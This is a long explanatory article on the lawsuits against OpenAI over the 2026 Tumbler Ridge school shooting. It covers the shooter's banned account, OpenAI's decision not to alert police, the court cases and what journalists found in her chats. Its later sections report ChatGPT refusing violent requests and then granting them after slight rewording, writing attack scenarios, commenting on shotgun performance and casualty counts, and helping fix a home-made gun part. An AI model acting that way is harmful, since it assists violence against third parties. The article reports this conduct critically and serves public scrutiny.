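# The lawsuits against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooter's use of ChatGPT

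## What happened in Tumbler Ridge, and how was ChatGPT involved?

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, shot dead eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in the Canadian province of British Columbia, and then killed herself. Eight months earlier OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, had banned an account of hers because of what she wrote there about gun violence. Families of the dead, survivors and the provincial government are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. They argue that the company should have warned the police and that ChatGPT gave the shooter tactical advice. OpenAI admits that it banned the account and alerted nobody, but no court has yet decided whether that makes it liable.

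OpenAI and the police have confirmed part of this story. Other parts are based on journalists' unnamed sources or on court filings by people trying to win a case, so it matters who made each claim.

### The attack

Tumbler Ridge lies in the Rocky Mountains near the border with Alberta. The 2021 census counted 2,399 residents, while the news agency AP (2026) gives the population as 2,700. The secondary school had 191 pupils that year, in grades 7 to 12. The shooter had attended the school but dropped out about four years before the attack. The mayor, Darryl Krakowka, expected to know every victim because the town is so small.

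The shooter first killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at the family's house on Fellers Avenue. Police believe she used a shotgun. She then drove about 1.5 kilometres to the school, found one door locked, entered through another and opened fire with a rifle. One victim died in a stairwell and five died in the library. When officers arrived, she shot at them, retreated into an empty room and killed herself.

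The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force that polices the town, received the first report from the school at about 1:20 p.m., according to the RCMP's *Police Emergency Alert incident in Tumbler Ridge cancelled* (2026). Other accounts give the time as 2:20 p.m., the same moment in Mountain time. Officers learned of the two deaths at the house only after the call from the school.

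Two days later the RCMP (2026) published the names of the dead. Those killed at the school were Abel Mwansa, Kylie Smith, Zoey Benoit and Ticaria Lampert, all 12; Ezekiel Schofield, 13; and Shannda Aviugana-Durand, 39, an education assistant. Those killed at the house were Jennifer Jacobs, 39, and her son Emmett, 11. Some news reports call Emmett the shooter's stepbrother and Aviugana-Durand a teacher.

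Published reports give the death toll as eight, nine or ten. On the first evening the RCMP counted ten dead: six in the school, two in the house, one victim who had died on the way to hospital, and the shooter. Pattison Media's *Suspect acted alone among details released about Tumbler Ridge tragedy* (2026) reported that the force lowered the count to nine the next day because a victim it had believed dead was alive. The figure of eight excludes the shooter.

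Counts of the injured vary more, and most of the people counted were not shot. The RCMP first reported two people in hospital with serious or life-threatening injuries and about 25 others being assessed at the local medical centre, which together make the 27 that some accounts use. ABC News' *Washington resident conspired with Canadian school shooter before attack, officials say* (2026) gives 25 wounded, and NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) gives around two dozen. The two survivors who were shot were a 19-year-old woman, who left hospital within a week, and 12-year-old Maya Gebala, who has a brain injury with permanent effects on her mind and body. Gebala stayed in hospital until October and is among the plaintiffs against OpenAI.

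The RCMP has not announced a motive. Officers already knew the shooter from several visits to the home, some over her mental health. The origin of the rifle she used at the school is disputed. Three days after the attack, the RCMP said in its *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) that it had never seized the main weapon and did not know where it came from. Eight months later, the Canadian Press reported in *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter’s guns, including ‘SKS’ once confiscated by RCMP* (2026) on an American court filing that suggests the RCMP had seized it.

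### The two ChatGPT accounts

A chatbot is a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. ChatGPT composes each reply afresh, using a statistical model that OpenAI trained on very large amounts of text, and it draws on what the user wrote earlier in the conversation. People use it for homework and recipes, and some use it as a confidant. As Mother Jones pointed out in an article of April 2026, other people can notice and report an alarming post on social media, whereas almost nobody outside the company can see what a user types to a chatbot. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, which it discloses.)

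OpenAI's staff cannot read every conversation. By the company's figures at that time, ChatGPT had more than 800 million users and handled over 2.5 billion queries a day. Software therefore scans the traffic for signs of misuse and flags some accounts for a person to review. If the reviewer finds that the user has broken the rules, OpenAI can ban the account, and if the case looks dangerous enough, it can refer the case to the police.

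Banning a user is a much smaller step than referring them to the police. A ban closes the account but does not alert the police, the family or anyone else. The user can still try to sign up again under other details or move to another company's chatbot.

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the shooter's first ChatGPT account. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's usage policies and whether the case warranted a referral, according to a letter to the Canadian government from Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president for global policy (O’Leary (2026)). OpenAI then banned the account. It told AP that its systems had picked up the account in a search for "furtherance of violent activities". According to the Wall Street Journal, as summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, the messages described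 scenarios of gun violence over several days.

OpenAI did not contact the police in 2025. Its test for doing so at the time was whether a case involved a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and O'Leary wrote that reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning" in what they could see. About a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to contact the police before the company decided not to. The plaintiffs allege that the safety team urged a referral and OpenAI's leaders overruled it. The company's letter does not address that allegation.

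The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it missed her second account, which the company found only after the RCMP had named her publicly. OpenAI then gave the account to the police. O'Leary did not say when the shooter had opened it or what she had used it for. Those details matter to the lawsuits because a warning in June 2025 could have been based only on the first account, while anything ChatGPT told the shooter in the last months before the attack would be in the second.

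**Contact with the police.** OpenAI has said that it "proactively reached out" to the RCMP after the attack. Global News reported the provincial government's timeline of that contact. OpenAI staff met a provincial representative on 11 February, the day after the shooting and the day the RCMP named the shooter, to discuss a possible office in Canada. The meeting had been arranged weeks before. On 12 February the company asked the province for a contact at the RCMP, and an official put the two in touch. The province says OpenAI did not tell anyone in government that it might hold evidence about the shootings. The RCMP has confirmed the contact. According to a summary of the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, a spokesman told the newspaper that OpenAI had "reached out to the RCMP after the incident". OpenAI may have needed a day to match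 the name to an account, but nobody has said so publicly.

The public learned of this on Friday 20 February, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account, that staff had debated whether to call the police, and that the company had decided not to. OpenAI confirmed the same day that it had banned the account and had not referred it to the police. On Saturday it repeated to reporters that the account had not met its threshold for referral.

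The Canadian government summoned OpenAI to Ottawa, where ministers met its representatives on Tuesday 24 February. O'Leary's letter followed that Thursday and disclosed the second account publicly for the first time. She also wrote that under its newer rules OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it found the account today. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called this "cold comfort" for the families (AP, 2026). In late April, Altman apologised in a letter to the local newspaper, Tumbler RidgeLines, writing that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the authorities (Fortune, 2026).

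### Civil suits and a criminal case

Two sorts of court case have come out of the attack, and news reports sometimes run them together.

In a civil lawsuit, a person, company or government (the plaintiff) asks a court to hold someone else responsible for a wrong, usually by ordering them to pay money. The suit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiffs give their account of what happened and argue that the law entitles them to a remedy. They write it before the defendant has answered and before any judge or jury has weighed the evidence. To win at trial in an American court, plaintiffs generally have to show that their account is more likely true than not. A defendant who loses may have to pay a great deal of money but does not go to prison.

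All the Tumbler Ridge cases against OpenAI now before the federal court in San Francisco are of this kind. Families filed seven of them on 29 April, and lawyers for victims added thirty more on 2 September. British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. In announcing it, the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also complained that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

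In a criminal case, prosecutors acting for the state must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and a conviction can mean prison. The shooter could not be tried because she had died. The RCMP at first thought that she had acted alone, but on 6 October U.S. authorities in Seattle announced the arrest of James Cody Bryant, a 30-year-old from Bellingham, Washington. According to ABC News, they allege that Bryant was in touch with the shooter for six months before the attack, advised her on firearms and on hiding her plans, sent money for a lighter to use with an explosive device, and agreed to help broadcast the attack. They also say that he tried at various points to talk her out of it, but never called the police.

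Bryant's case also began with a complaint, which in a criminal court sets out the charge. The charge in such a document "is only an allegation", as the U.S. Attorney's Office in Seattle wrote in its notice of an unrelated conspiracy case, so the caution about civil complaints applies here too. A grand jury, a panel of citizens who hear the prosecution's evidence, has since indicted Bryant for conspiracy to murder persons in a foreign country. This means there is probable cause to pursue the case, as The Canadian Press explained in *U.S. grand jury indicts alleged Tumbler Ridge conspirator James Bryant* (2026), but it is far short of a finding of guilt.

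The case is still relevant to the civil suits because, if the allegations are true, at least one person knew much more about the plan than OpenAI's reviewers could have known in June 2025. OpenAI's lawyers have an obvious reason to point this out.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner, an independent agency, wants documents from OpenAI about the shooting. OpenAI is contesting the order to produce them, the Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

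OpenAI and Altman asked the court hearing the civil suits to keep the shooter's chat logs sealed. In the latest ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused most of that request, as the Canadian Press reported in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She set the release for 8 December but withheld the conversations about weapons and explosives. As of 6 December, what outsiders know of the chats still comes mostly from journalists and the plaintiffs.

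### Timeline

- **June 2025:** OpenAI's automated system flags the shooter's first account. The company bans it and does not contact the police.
- **10 February 2026:** The shooter kills two people at home and six at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, then herself.
- **12 February 2026:** OpenAI asks the provincial government for a contact at the RCMP.
- **20 February 2026:** The Wall Street Journal reports the ban and the staff debate. OpenAI confirms that it made no referral.
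- **26 February 2026:** OpenAI discloses the second account in its letter to the Canadian government.
- **Late April 2026:** Altman apologises to the town in its local newspaper.
- **29 April 2026:** Families file seven lawsuits in San Francisco.
- **2 September 2026:** Lawyers for victims file thirty more.
- **21 September 2026:** British Columbia announces its own suit against OpenAI and Altman.
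- **6 October 2026:** U.S. authorities announce Bryant's arrest. News of the indictment follows on 14 October.
- **30 October 2026:** News breaks that OpenAI is challenging the privacy commissioner's order.
- **3 December 2026:** Judge Corley orders the release of most of the chat logs, with 8 December as the date.

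## Who is suing OpenAI, and for what?

By mid-November 2026, OpenAI and Altman faced 41 lawsuits over the attack, all in the federal court in San Francisco. The plaintiffs are bereaved families, survivors, the local school district and the government of British Columbia. All the plaintiffs claim mainly that OpenAI should have called the police in June 2025, but they seek different remedies because their losses differ.

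| Filed (2026) | Court | Plaintiffs | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Supreme Court of British Columbia | Maya Gebala, through her mother, Cia Edmonds | Damages (an American suit has since replaced this claim) |
| 29 April | U.S. District Court, San Francisco | Gebala, and the families of the six people who died at the school | Damages, probably more than US$1 billion according to their lawyer |
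| 2 September | U.S. District Court, San Francisco | Thirty pupils, teachers and a principal who were at the school | Damages |
| 21 September | U.S. District Court, San Francisco | The province of British Columbia | Its costs, and an order changing how OpenAI handles violent chats |

### How one claim became 41

Edmonds sued first, a month after the attack, while her daughter was still in hospital. She alleged that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT in a way that risked making users "psychologically and socially dependent" on it, CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI* reported. She also alleged that the company had "specific knowledge" of the shooter's long-range planning and took no steps to act on it. Both accusations recur in the later cases. OpenAI did take one step, banning the shooter, and it denies that its reviewers saw credible and imminent planning.

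The Canadian claim was the main case for about seven weeks. On 29 April, Jay Edelson, a Chicago lawyer who had already brought wrongful-death cases against OpenAI, filed seven suits in San Francisco, one for Gebala and one for the family of each person killed at the school, according to Tumbler RidgeLines' *Families of shooting victims file suit*. None of the seven is for the shooter's mother or half-brother. Six were new, and Gebala's was to replace the claim in British Columbia. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI* reported that the lawyers "severed", or split off, some of the Canadian litigation to pursue it in the United States.

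Edelson said on the day of filing that the plaintiffs would likely seek more than US$1 billion, according to battlefordsNOW's *Tumbler Ridge families likely to seek US$1 billion in lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court has assessed that figure, which is far too large to represent only medical bills and lost earnings. The families' Canadian lawyer told Q107 that a Canadian court could not express society's condemnation, or deter misconduct, in a case against a company of this size. Condemnation and deterrence are the purposes of punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish a defendant.

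Some kind of mediation followed, but it failed. Premier David Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away, called that inexcusable and disgraceful, and said it led to the next thirty suits, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

Those suits came on 2 September from people who had been in the school during the attack. Only two survivors had gunshot wounds, and one of them, Gebala, had already sued, so at least 29 of the thirty new plaintiffs must be seeking compensation for something else, such as trauma. Their cases are harder because, in California, a person without physical injuries who sues over distress caused by carelessness usually has to show either that the defendant owed them a direct duty or that they saw a close relative come to harm. A teacher who hid in a classroom may have trouble showing either, even if they suffered badly.

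The September plaintiffs also alleged that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who runs its public relations and political work, took part in the decision not to call the police. In April the families had said that OpenAI's leadership overruled its safety team. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the new allegation and a denial from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision, and said that the investigators report to Kwon himself. The plaintiffs also alleged that the risk of real deaths "never factored into the calculation", or else that OpenAI accepted that risk to protect its brand (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). Kwon denied that as well.

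The province announced on 7 July that it had hired law firms in Canada and the United States, according to *Government to pursue legal options against OpenAI, retains counsel* (Hitchins, 2026). In early September Eby said the province would join the litigation as long as this did not hinder the families. It did not file until 21 September, in the same court. Attorney General Niki Sharma described the suit as "running parallel" to the others.

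British Columbia bases its case on much the same account as the families. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," its lawyers wrote in a filing that Weichel quoted. They added that OpenAI had advertised ChatGPT as safe and promised protections for minors and the public that were "inadequate and unenforced".

The province, however, is claiming for losses it suffered as a government. Officials say any proceeds would support the town and help replace the school, which crews began tearing down in the summer. American courts have often refused to let governments bill a wrongdoer for ordinary police and ambulance work, because taxpayers fund those services for such emergencies. The demolished school may be easier to claim for than the emergency response. Unlike damages, the injunction (court order) that the province wants would also govern how OpenAI treats users in future,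 including those with no connection to Tumbler Ridge.

The counts of seven, thirty and one lawsuits add up to 38. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) gives a total of 41 by the time OpenAI asked the court to dismiss them all in November. The school district filed one of the three additional suits.

### The "tactical advice" headlines of October

In October, some headlines gave the impression of a new lawsuit about tactical advice. One example is Kitson (2026), *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, published on 19 October. The article describes the April and September cases as a single civil suit by the victims' families and the province, and mentions no new complaint. The "tactical advice" in the headline refers to a report that the shooter asked ChatGPT how effective shotguns are in confined spaces.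 In most of the article, lawyers and researchers discuss whether AI companies should have to warn the police.

Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* put the total at 37 in early September, so the three extra suits were probably filed between then and 18 November. One of them may have been filed in October, but the headline was not about it.

On 29 October, Mark Stacey, who lost his wife at the school, made an important filing in an existing case. He argued that OpenAI owed a duty like that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone. The filing was part of the dispute over whether the cases should go ahead.

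### What Gebala's lawyers have to prove

Gebala survived with severe injuries, and her mother had already sued once before this case. The current suit, M.G. v. Altman (No. 3:26-cv-03704), was filed in 2026 in the federal court's San Francisco division. The title uses her initials because federal courts do not print children's names in public filings.

The complaint contains nine claims. That is less sprawling than it sounds, because lawyers commonly plead several claims on the same facts. Each claim has its own requirements, and a plaintiff who fails on one can still win on another. News coverage of the April suits has concentrated on three theories:

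- **Negligence.** Gebala must show that OpenAI owed her a duty to take reasonable care, that it fell short, and that this failure was a cause of her injuries.
- **Strict product liability.** She must show that ChatGPT is a product, that it had a defect when OpenAI released it, and that the defect helped to cause her injuries when someone used it in a foreseeable way. She does not have to show that OpenAI was careless.
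- **Aiding and abetting.** She must show that the defendants knew the shooter was going to commit the wrong and gave her substantial help or encouragement.

The bereaved families need a further legal basis for their claims because a dead person cannot sue. Close relatives can bring a wrongful-death claim for their own loss, and the estate can claim what the dead person could have recovered if they had lived. Both claims depend on proving an underlying wrong, such as negligence. Gebala is alive and can claim for her own injuries and the decades of care she will need.

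The three legal theories concern different events. The negligence claim, as the press mostly describes it, is that reviewers read the messages on the first account and somebody chose not to report them. The product claim is about the software. In her complaint Gebala blames GPT-4o, the OpenAI model released in May 2024, and the April plaintiffs allege that it played a crucial role in the attack, according to Michigan Public (2026). The product claim could survive even if a jury decided that the reviewers had made a defensible judgement in June 2025, because it does not depend on what any employee knew.

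Aiding and abetting looks like the hardest of the three to prove, because it requires knowledge. OpenAI says it did not find the shooter's second account until after the attack, which would mean no employee knew what the shooter was asking in the last months. The plaintiffs would have to rely on what staff learned from the first account, or persuade a court that the program's handling of the conversation counts as the company's knowledge. Accepting the second argument would make new law, and the change would be very large, because OpenAI would then be treated as knowing the contents of billions of messages that nobody there has read.

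### Why Altman is a defendant

To hold a chief executive liable for a company's wrongdoing under California law, plaintiffs generally have to show that the executive personally took part in it, directed it or authorised it. The allegation about internal approval is therefore especially important. In a complaint by Deidre Rushlow, who taught seventh grade at the school, the lawyers wrote that Lehane or someone under him had decided not to call the police and that Altman had ratified the decision.

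They made that allegation "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they believe something is true but lack first-hand proof. They usually hope to find the proof later, when the other side has to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The claim against Altman therefore has less support, for now, than the claim against the company. OpenAI admits that it reviewed the account and made no referral, but it has not admitted that Altman approved the decision or even heard of it at the time. His apology in April doesn't establish either, since he could have been apologizing for a decision the company made without him.

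Lehane is not a defendant, although the September plaintiffs give him a central role in their account. If Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, were dismissed from the cases, the suits against the company could continue, and any large payment would more likely come from the company than from him.

### Why Canadians are suing in California

Foreign citizens can sue in American courts. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so courts there have jurisdiction over it, and federal courts can hear disputes between foreign citizens and Americans when more than $75,000 is at stake. Christopher Robinette, a law professor in Los Angeles, told CFJC Today that foreign citizens bring such cases fairly often.

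Money is a large part of the reason. The families' lawyers say that in British Columbia the estates of the murdered children cannot claim damages from OpenAI, and that most of the parents could recover nothing under the province's Family Compensation Act. The Act mainly replaces financial support that relatives have lost, which a 12-year-old does not provide. Robinette said California caps wrongful-death damages only in medical malpractice cases. Canadian courts would award Gebala the cost of her future care, but they cap damages for pain and suffering. The Supreme Court of Canada set that cap at C$100,000 in 1978, and inflation has since raised it to over C$400,000.

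When asked why a Canadian government was suing abroad, Sharma gave another reason, saying that OpenAI had decided in the United States not to report the shooter.

Although the families are suing in California, a federal court there can apply British Columbia's law to particular questions, including damages, because it follows the state's rules for choosing between legal systems. Hurtado v. Superior Court (1974) offers the families some support. In that case, relatives of a Mexican man sued Californians over his death, and California's supreme court refused to apply Mexico's low limit on damages because the limit existed to protect Mexican defendants and there were none. A court could reason the same way about British Columbia's rules, since OpenAI is not based there. One difference is that the death in Hurtado happened in California, while the Tumbler Ridge deaths happened in British Columbia.

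### OpenAI's response in court

OpenAI has tried two ways of ending the cases. It first argued that they were filed in the wrong country, a ground for dismissal that American lawyers call forum non conveniens. *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Proctor, 2026) reported the request on 17 September, about two weeks after plaintiffs filed the thirty new suits. A federal judge in California cannot transfer a case to a Canadian court, so a judge who agreed with OpenAI would dismiss the cases, and the plaintiffs would have to start again in British Columbia.

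*OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) gives the company's reasons. OpenAI argued that the witnesses and records are in British Columbia, where a court can more easily compel people to give evidence. It also argued that the attack raises questions about local police, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools, and that the province's interest in these "far outweighs" California's interest in regulating companies based there. These issues hint at the defence OpenAI may raise. If it wants to tell a jury that the RCMP or the health services had better chances to stop the shooter, it will need evidence from Canadian officers, doctors and files.

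The individual plaintiffs replied on 5 November that nearly everyone who reviewed the shooter's account was based in California, and that some families might recover little beyond funeral costs under British Columbia's rules. OpenAI thus ties the case to the shooting, while the plaintiffs tie it to the decision eight months earlier.

The leading precedent, Piper Aircraft v. Reyno (1981), is unfavourable to the families. After a plane crash in Scotland killed only Scottish residents, their representative sued the American manufacturers in the United States and admitted choosing it for its more generous law. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissal. It held that a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court deserves less weight than a local plaintiff's, and that less favourable law abroad is not normally a reason to keep a case. It left an exception for a remedy so inadequate that it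 amounts to no remedy at all, and the argument about funeral costs seems aimed at that exception. The exception fits the parents of the dead children better than it fits Gebala, because a Canadian court could award her a lot of money.

OpenAI told the court that British Columbia's public interest called for a trial there. Within days, the provincial government filed its own suit in San Francisco, which made OpenAI's argument more awkward.

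OpenAI made its second attempt on Wednesday 18 November, when it and Altman asked the court to throw out all 41 suits on their substance. According to McIntyre, they argued mainly that the First Amendment, the U.S. Constitution's free-speech guarantee, protects conversations with chatbots, and that neither OpenAI nor Altman had a duty to warn the police. This motion is a little at odds with the earlier one, since a court in British Columbia would not apply the First Amendment, but defendants may argue in the alternative and commonly do.

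On a motion of this second kind, the judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would then give them a remedy. OpenAI could therefore lose the motion without anyone having proved that its leaders overruled the safety team, or win it even if they did. The judge may well dismiss only some of the nine claims, and judges often let plaintiffs rewrite a claim that has failed. A defendant who files such a motion can also postpone its formal answer, which admits or denies each allegation. For now, OpenAI's version of the facts comes mainly from its letters and public statements.

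### What happens next

The cases are before Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley. Her ruling of 3 December concerned only the secrecy of the chat logs. As of 6 December, no decision had been reported on either attempt to dismiss the suits. The ruling set 8 December for the release of most of the logs. It also requires the two sides to meet within 14 days, or by 17 December, to work out a narrower proposal for keeping the conversations about weapons and explosives sealed, The Canadian Press reported.

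The press has not reported a hearing date for the motions to dismiss. Under the court's standard rules, a motion filed on 18 November could not be heard before 23 December, and a judge with 41 cases to manage may well set a slower timetable. If Corley sends the cases to Canada, the plaintiffs should still have time to file there, because British Columbia generally allows two years from the discovery of a claim. If she keeps them and lets even one of the main claims proceed, the plaintiffs' lawyers can question OpenAI's employees under oath about what happened in June 2025.

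## What did ChatGPT tell the shooter?

ChatGPT wrote violent scenarios for the shooter, discussed guns and explosives with her and helped her fix a part she had made for a gun, according to journalists who examined her chats. They also found that it sometimes refused her requests and often urged her to get help. Most of this became public between late September and early December 2026, after most of the plaintiffs had sued.

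### What was public when the families sued

When the families filed their seven suits on 29 April, the public knew little about the chats beyond the Wall Street Journal's report that over several days they described gun violence. According to Bond, Gebala's complaint alleged that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the shooter's first account for "gun violence activity and planning".

That phrase describes what the shooter wrote about, but not how ChatGPT replied. It helps the negligence claim, but the product claim depends on the replies, and in April none had been published.

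The word "planning" is also disputed. O'Leary wrote that reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning" in the account. That could be true even if software flagged the account for planning, since a person could then have read the messages and disagreed.

The first detailed report on the chats came out on 24 September, three days after the province sued. Some of the lawyers may have known more than was public.

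### Where the information comes from

Mark Follman, the national affairs editor of Mother Jones, published the magazine's two reports on the chats, on 24 September and 19 November. He has covered mass shootings for more than a decade, according to Longreads (2026), and had tested ChatGPT's safeguards that spring. He told CTV News that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the shooter's ChatGPT history and spoken to several people who knew about the matter (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

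Follman has not named those people. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) noted that the September article did not describe its sources. Two days later, the agency was still cautious, referring in *‘Horrifying’* (2026) to "what it says were conversations" between the shooter and the chatbot.

That caution was reasonable because readers cannot tell who showed Follman the chats or who chose the portions he saw, and a selection of accurate quotations can still misrepresent the whole. Mother Jones' parent organisation is also in a copyright dispute with OpenAI. Sharma, then the attorney general, said she was shocked, but she was reacting to the article, so her response did not confirm it.

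Better support for the published quotations came on 3 December, when Judge Corley ruled on the secrecy of the logs. She wrote that many of the communications were already publicly known through media coverage, The Canadian Press reported. She probably would not have written that if she thought the quotations were false. But she was deciding what to unseal, and did not rule on whether any particular quotation was accurate.

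The Wall Street Journal was the second newsroom to examine the chats. Its article *The Red Flags OpenAI Ignored Before a Mass School Shooting* (2026) was online by 8 December, the date Corley had set for the release. The newspaper found dozens of chats in which the shooter made violent plans or acted out or fantasised about a mass shooting, and it reported that she got round the chatbot when it refused her. According to a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *美媒披露2.8万条对话* (2026), the newspaper analysed more than 28,000 messages from the two accounts, starting in August 2023, and found at least 39 conversations in which the shooter imagined a mass shooting.

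The 28,000 messages average about thirty a day over the two and a half years before the attack. Follman quotes a tiny part of them. The 39 conversations come from both accounts, so the total does not show how many of them OpenAI's reviewers could have read in June 2025.

OpenAI has said little about what ChatGPT told the shooter. Follman told CTV that he sent the company several rounds of detailed questions and asked for interviews, but it declined to answer anything about his reporting. He had asked, among other things, whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged the second account and, if so, how the company responded. In response to the December article, OpenAI repeated its earlier position on the ban and the missing referral. OpenAI faces 41 lawsuits and has good reason not to discuss evidence in the press, so its silence isn't evidence of whether the quotations are accurate.

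### Violent scenarios

Follman reported an exchange in which the shooter asked ChatGPT for a scenario about an attack on a college campus. ChatGPT declined, but wrote it after she changed the wording slightly, and commented on how a particular shotgun would perform in a crowded indoor space. According to Vennavally-Rao, it also discussed reloading and estimated how many people an attacker might hit. The headlines about "tactical advice" are largely about this material.

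It is arguable whether it deserves that name. OpenAI could say that the remarks are general comments on a common weapon, like those anyone can find in books or on gun forums. The plaintiffs could answer that, unlike a book, ChatGPT was replying to someone who had just asked about attacking students.

The exchange resembles the school attack in its setting but not in its weapon. Police believe the shooter used a shotgun to kill her mother and half-brother, but she used a rifle at the school. The difference makes it harder to argue that this answer helped her there.

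A second exchange was about the suffering of victims. According to *Tumbler Ridge* (Owen, 2026), a French-language account of the November report, the shooter said she wanted to know how people would feel as they watched her cruelty. ChatGPT replied that it could not provide instructions inciting violence but could discuss psychological and physiological aspects. She asked for a story and it refused. When she asked again with a small change, it agreed, called her "Jess" and described the story it would write from her point of view.

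This is a different sort of help from the comments on the shotgun, because a story about frightened victims does not teach anyone how to carry out an attack. The plaintiffs would have to argue that it encouraged her or made killing easier to imagine, which is hard to prove now that she is dead. But the exchange shows that ChatGPT could refuse a request and then grant nearly the same one moments later.

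Some of the replies were friendly in tone. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026), which the Canadian news site The Tyee published on 3 November, quotes the chatbot telling the shooter, "You can still be twisted." The March claim in British Columbia had accused OpenAI of designing ChatGPT in a way that could make users dependent on it, and the plaintiffs can now cite replies like this one.

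### How often ChatGPT tried to discourage her

Follman said from the start that ChatGPT sometimes pushed back, but coverage of his reports mostly quoted the answers it gave after the shooter had got round a refusal. The December analysis helps to correct that imbalance. 凤凰网 reported that in more than 2,000 messages, ChatGPT tried to stop or dissuade the shooter and repeatedly suggested she turn to a doctor, the emergency services or other outside help.

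That number is hard to interpret without knowing what she was asking. If the 28,000 messages include both sides of the conversation, ChatGPT wrote roughly half of them, and about one in seven of its replies tried to discourage her. Many of the other replies may have been about ordinary things that didn't call for discouragement. The share of her violent requests that ChatGPT refused and kept refusing would be more useful, but it can't be calculated from these totals.

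OpenAI can cite the 2,000 messages as evidence that its safeguards were working, if imperfectly, and that the chatbot kept directing the shooter to people who could have helped her. The plaintiffs can use the same messages to ask why so many warnings to her led to only one human review that OpenAI has disclosed, in June 2025.

### The gun part and the explosives

Follman's November report is about a real gun part that the shooter had made with a 3D printer. In September 2025, three months after the ban, she uploaded a photograph of the part, which had the name "Jess" on it. ChatGPT replied, "That's super cute," and praised the quality of the printing (Owen, 2026, *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'*). ChatGPT later helped her solve a mechanical problem with the part and offered more technical help if she supplied the details.

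This may be the most damaging exchange for OpenAI reported so far, because ChatGPT gave the shooter practical help with a part she had already made. Canadian law restricts such parts, and hers, as she described it, was probably illegal for most semi-automatic rifles.

OpenAI can point out that the lines Owen quotes do not mention hurting anyone, and that hobbyists in the United States make gun parts at home too. To show that this help contributed to the deaths, the plaintiffs would probably need evidence that the shooter used the part, or something she learned from making it, in the attack.

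The plaintiffs would also need to show which model wrote the replies. They criticize GPT-4o in their complaints, but OpenAI made the newer GPT-5 the default in August 2025, while letting paying customers keep using GPT-4o. The earliest chats cannot have come from GPT-4o, because they began nine months before its release.

The request for technical help looks more alarming beside the rest of the account. Follman wrote that in the same months the shooter's chats dealt with home-made explosives, ways to commit suicide and vivid stories of mass shootings. Armed with Reason (2026), in *GVPanorama*, a newsletter about gun violence, quoted him on this under a headline saying that ChatGPT had helped her build "3D-Printed Weapons", but the replies that Owen quotes are about one part, not a whole gun. The headline of Dupré (2026), *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*, an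 article for the technology site Futurism, also goes further than the published quotations, describing advice on how to "maximize casualties". The quoted remarks, which compare settings and estimate a death toll, are bad enough, but they are not a plan for killing as many people as possible.

Much less is public about the explosives. Follman reported that the subject came up, and Corley's ruling refers to conversations involving "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives or other weapons. She used those words when granting redactions the plaintiffs had requested, so they are not a finding that ChatGPT gave working instructions. But they indicate that the logs contain material on weapons that she and the plaintiffs considered unsafe to publish.

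Bryant allegedly paid for a lighter to use with an explosive device, so she may have done more than talk about explosives. For now, the public cannot check whether ChatGPT gave her any real help with such a device, because Corley has held back the conversations about explosives.

### Fame, images and mental health

Follman told CTV that the accounts also contained long fantasies about mass killing, talk of becoming notorious in the media and online, and graphic images of deadly violence and self-harm that the shooter had uploaded. Vennavally-Rao quotes Follman's description of this material but none of ChatGPT's replies. The material is therefore better evidence of the shooter's state of mind, and of what OpenAI could have found by looking, than of what the chatbot did.

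Judge Corley wrote in her ruling that a central issue in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to a person "who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". According to The Canadian Press, Corley included the allegation that the chatbot had answered requests for violent sexualised fantasies. She used the word "allegedly" for those answers, but not when she wrote that the shooter had identified herself as a minor.

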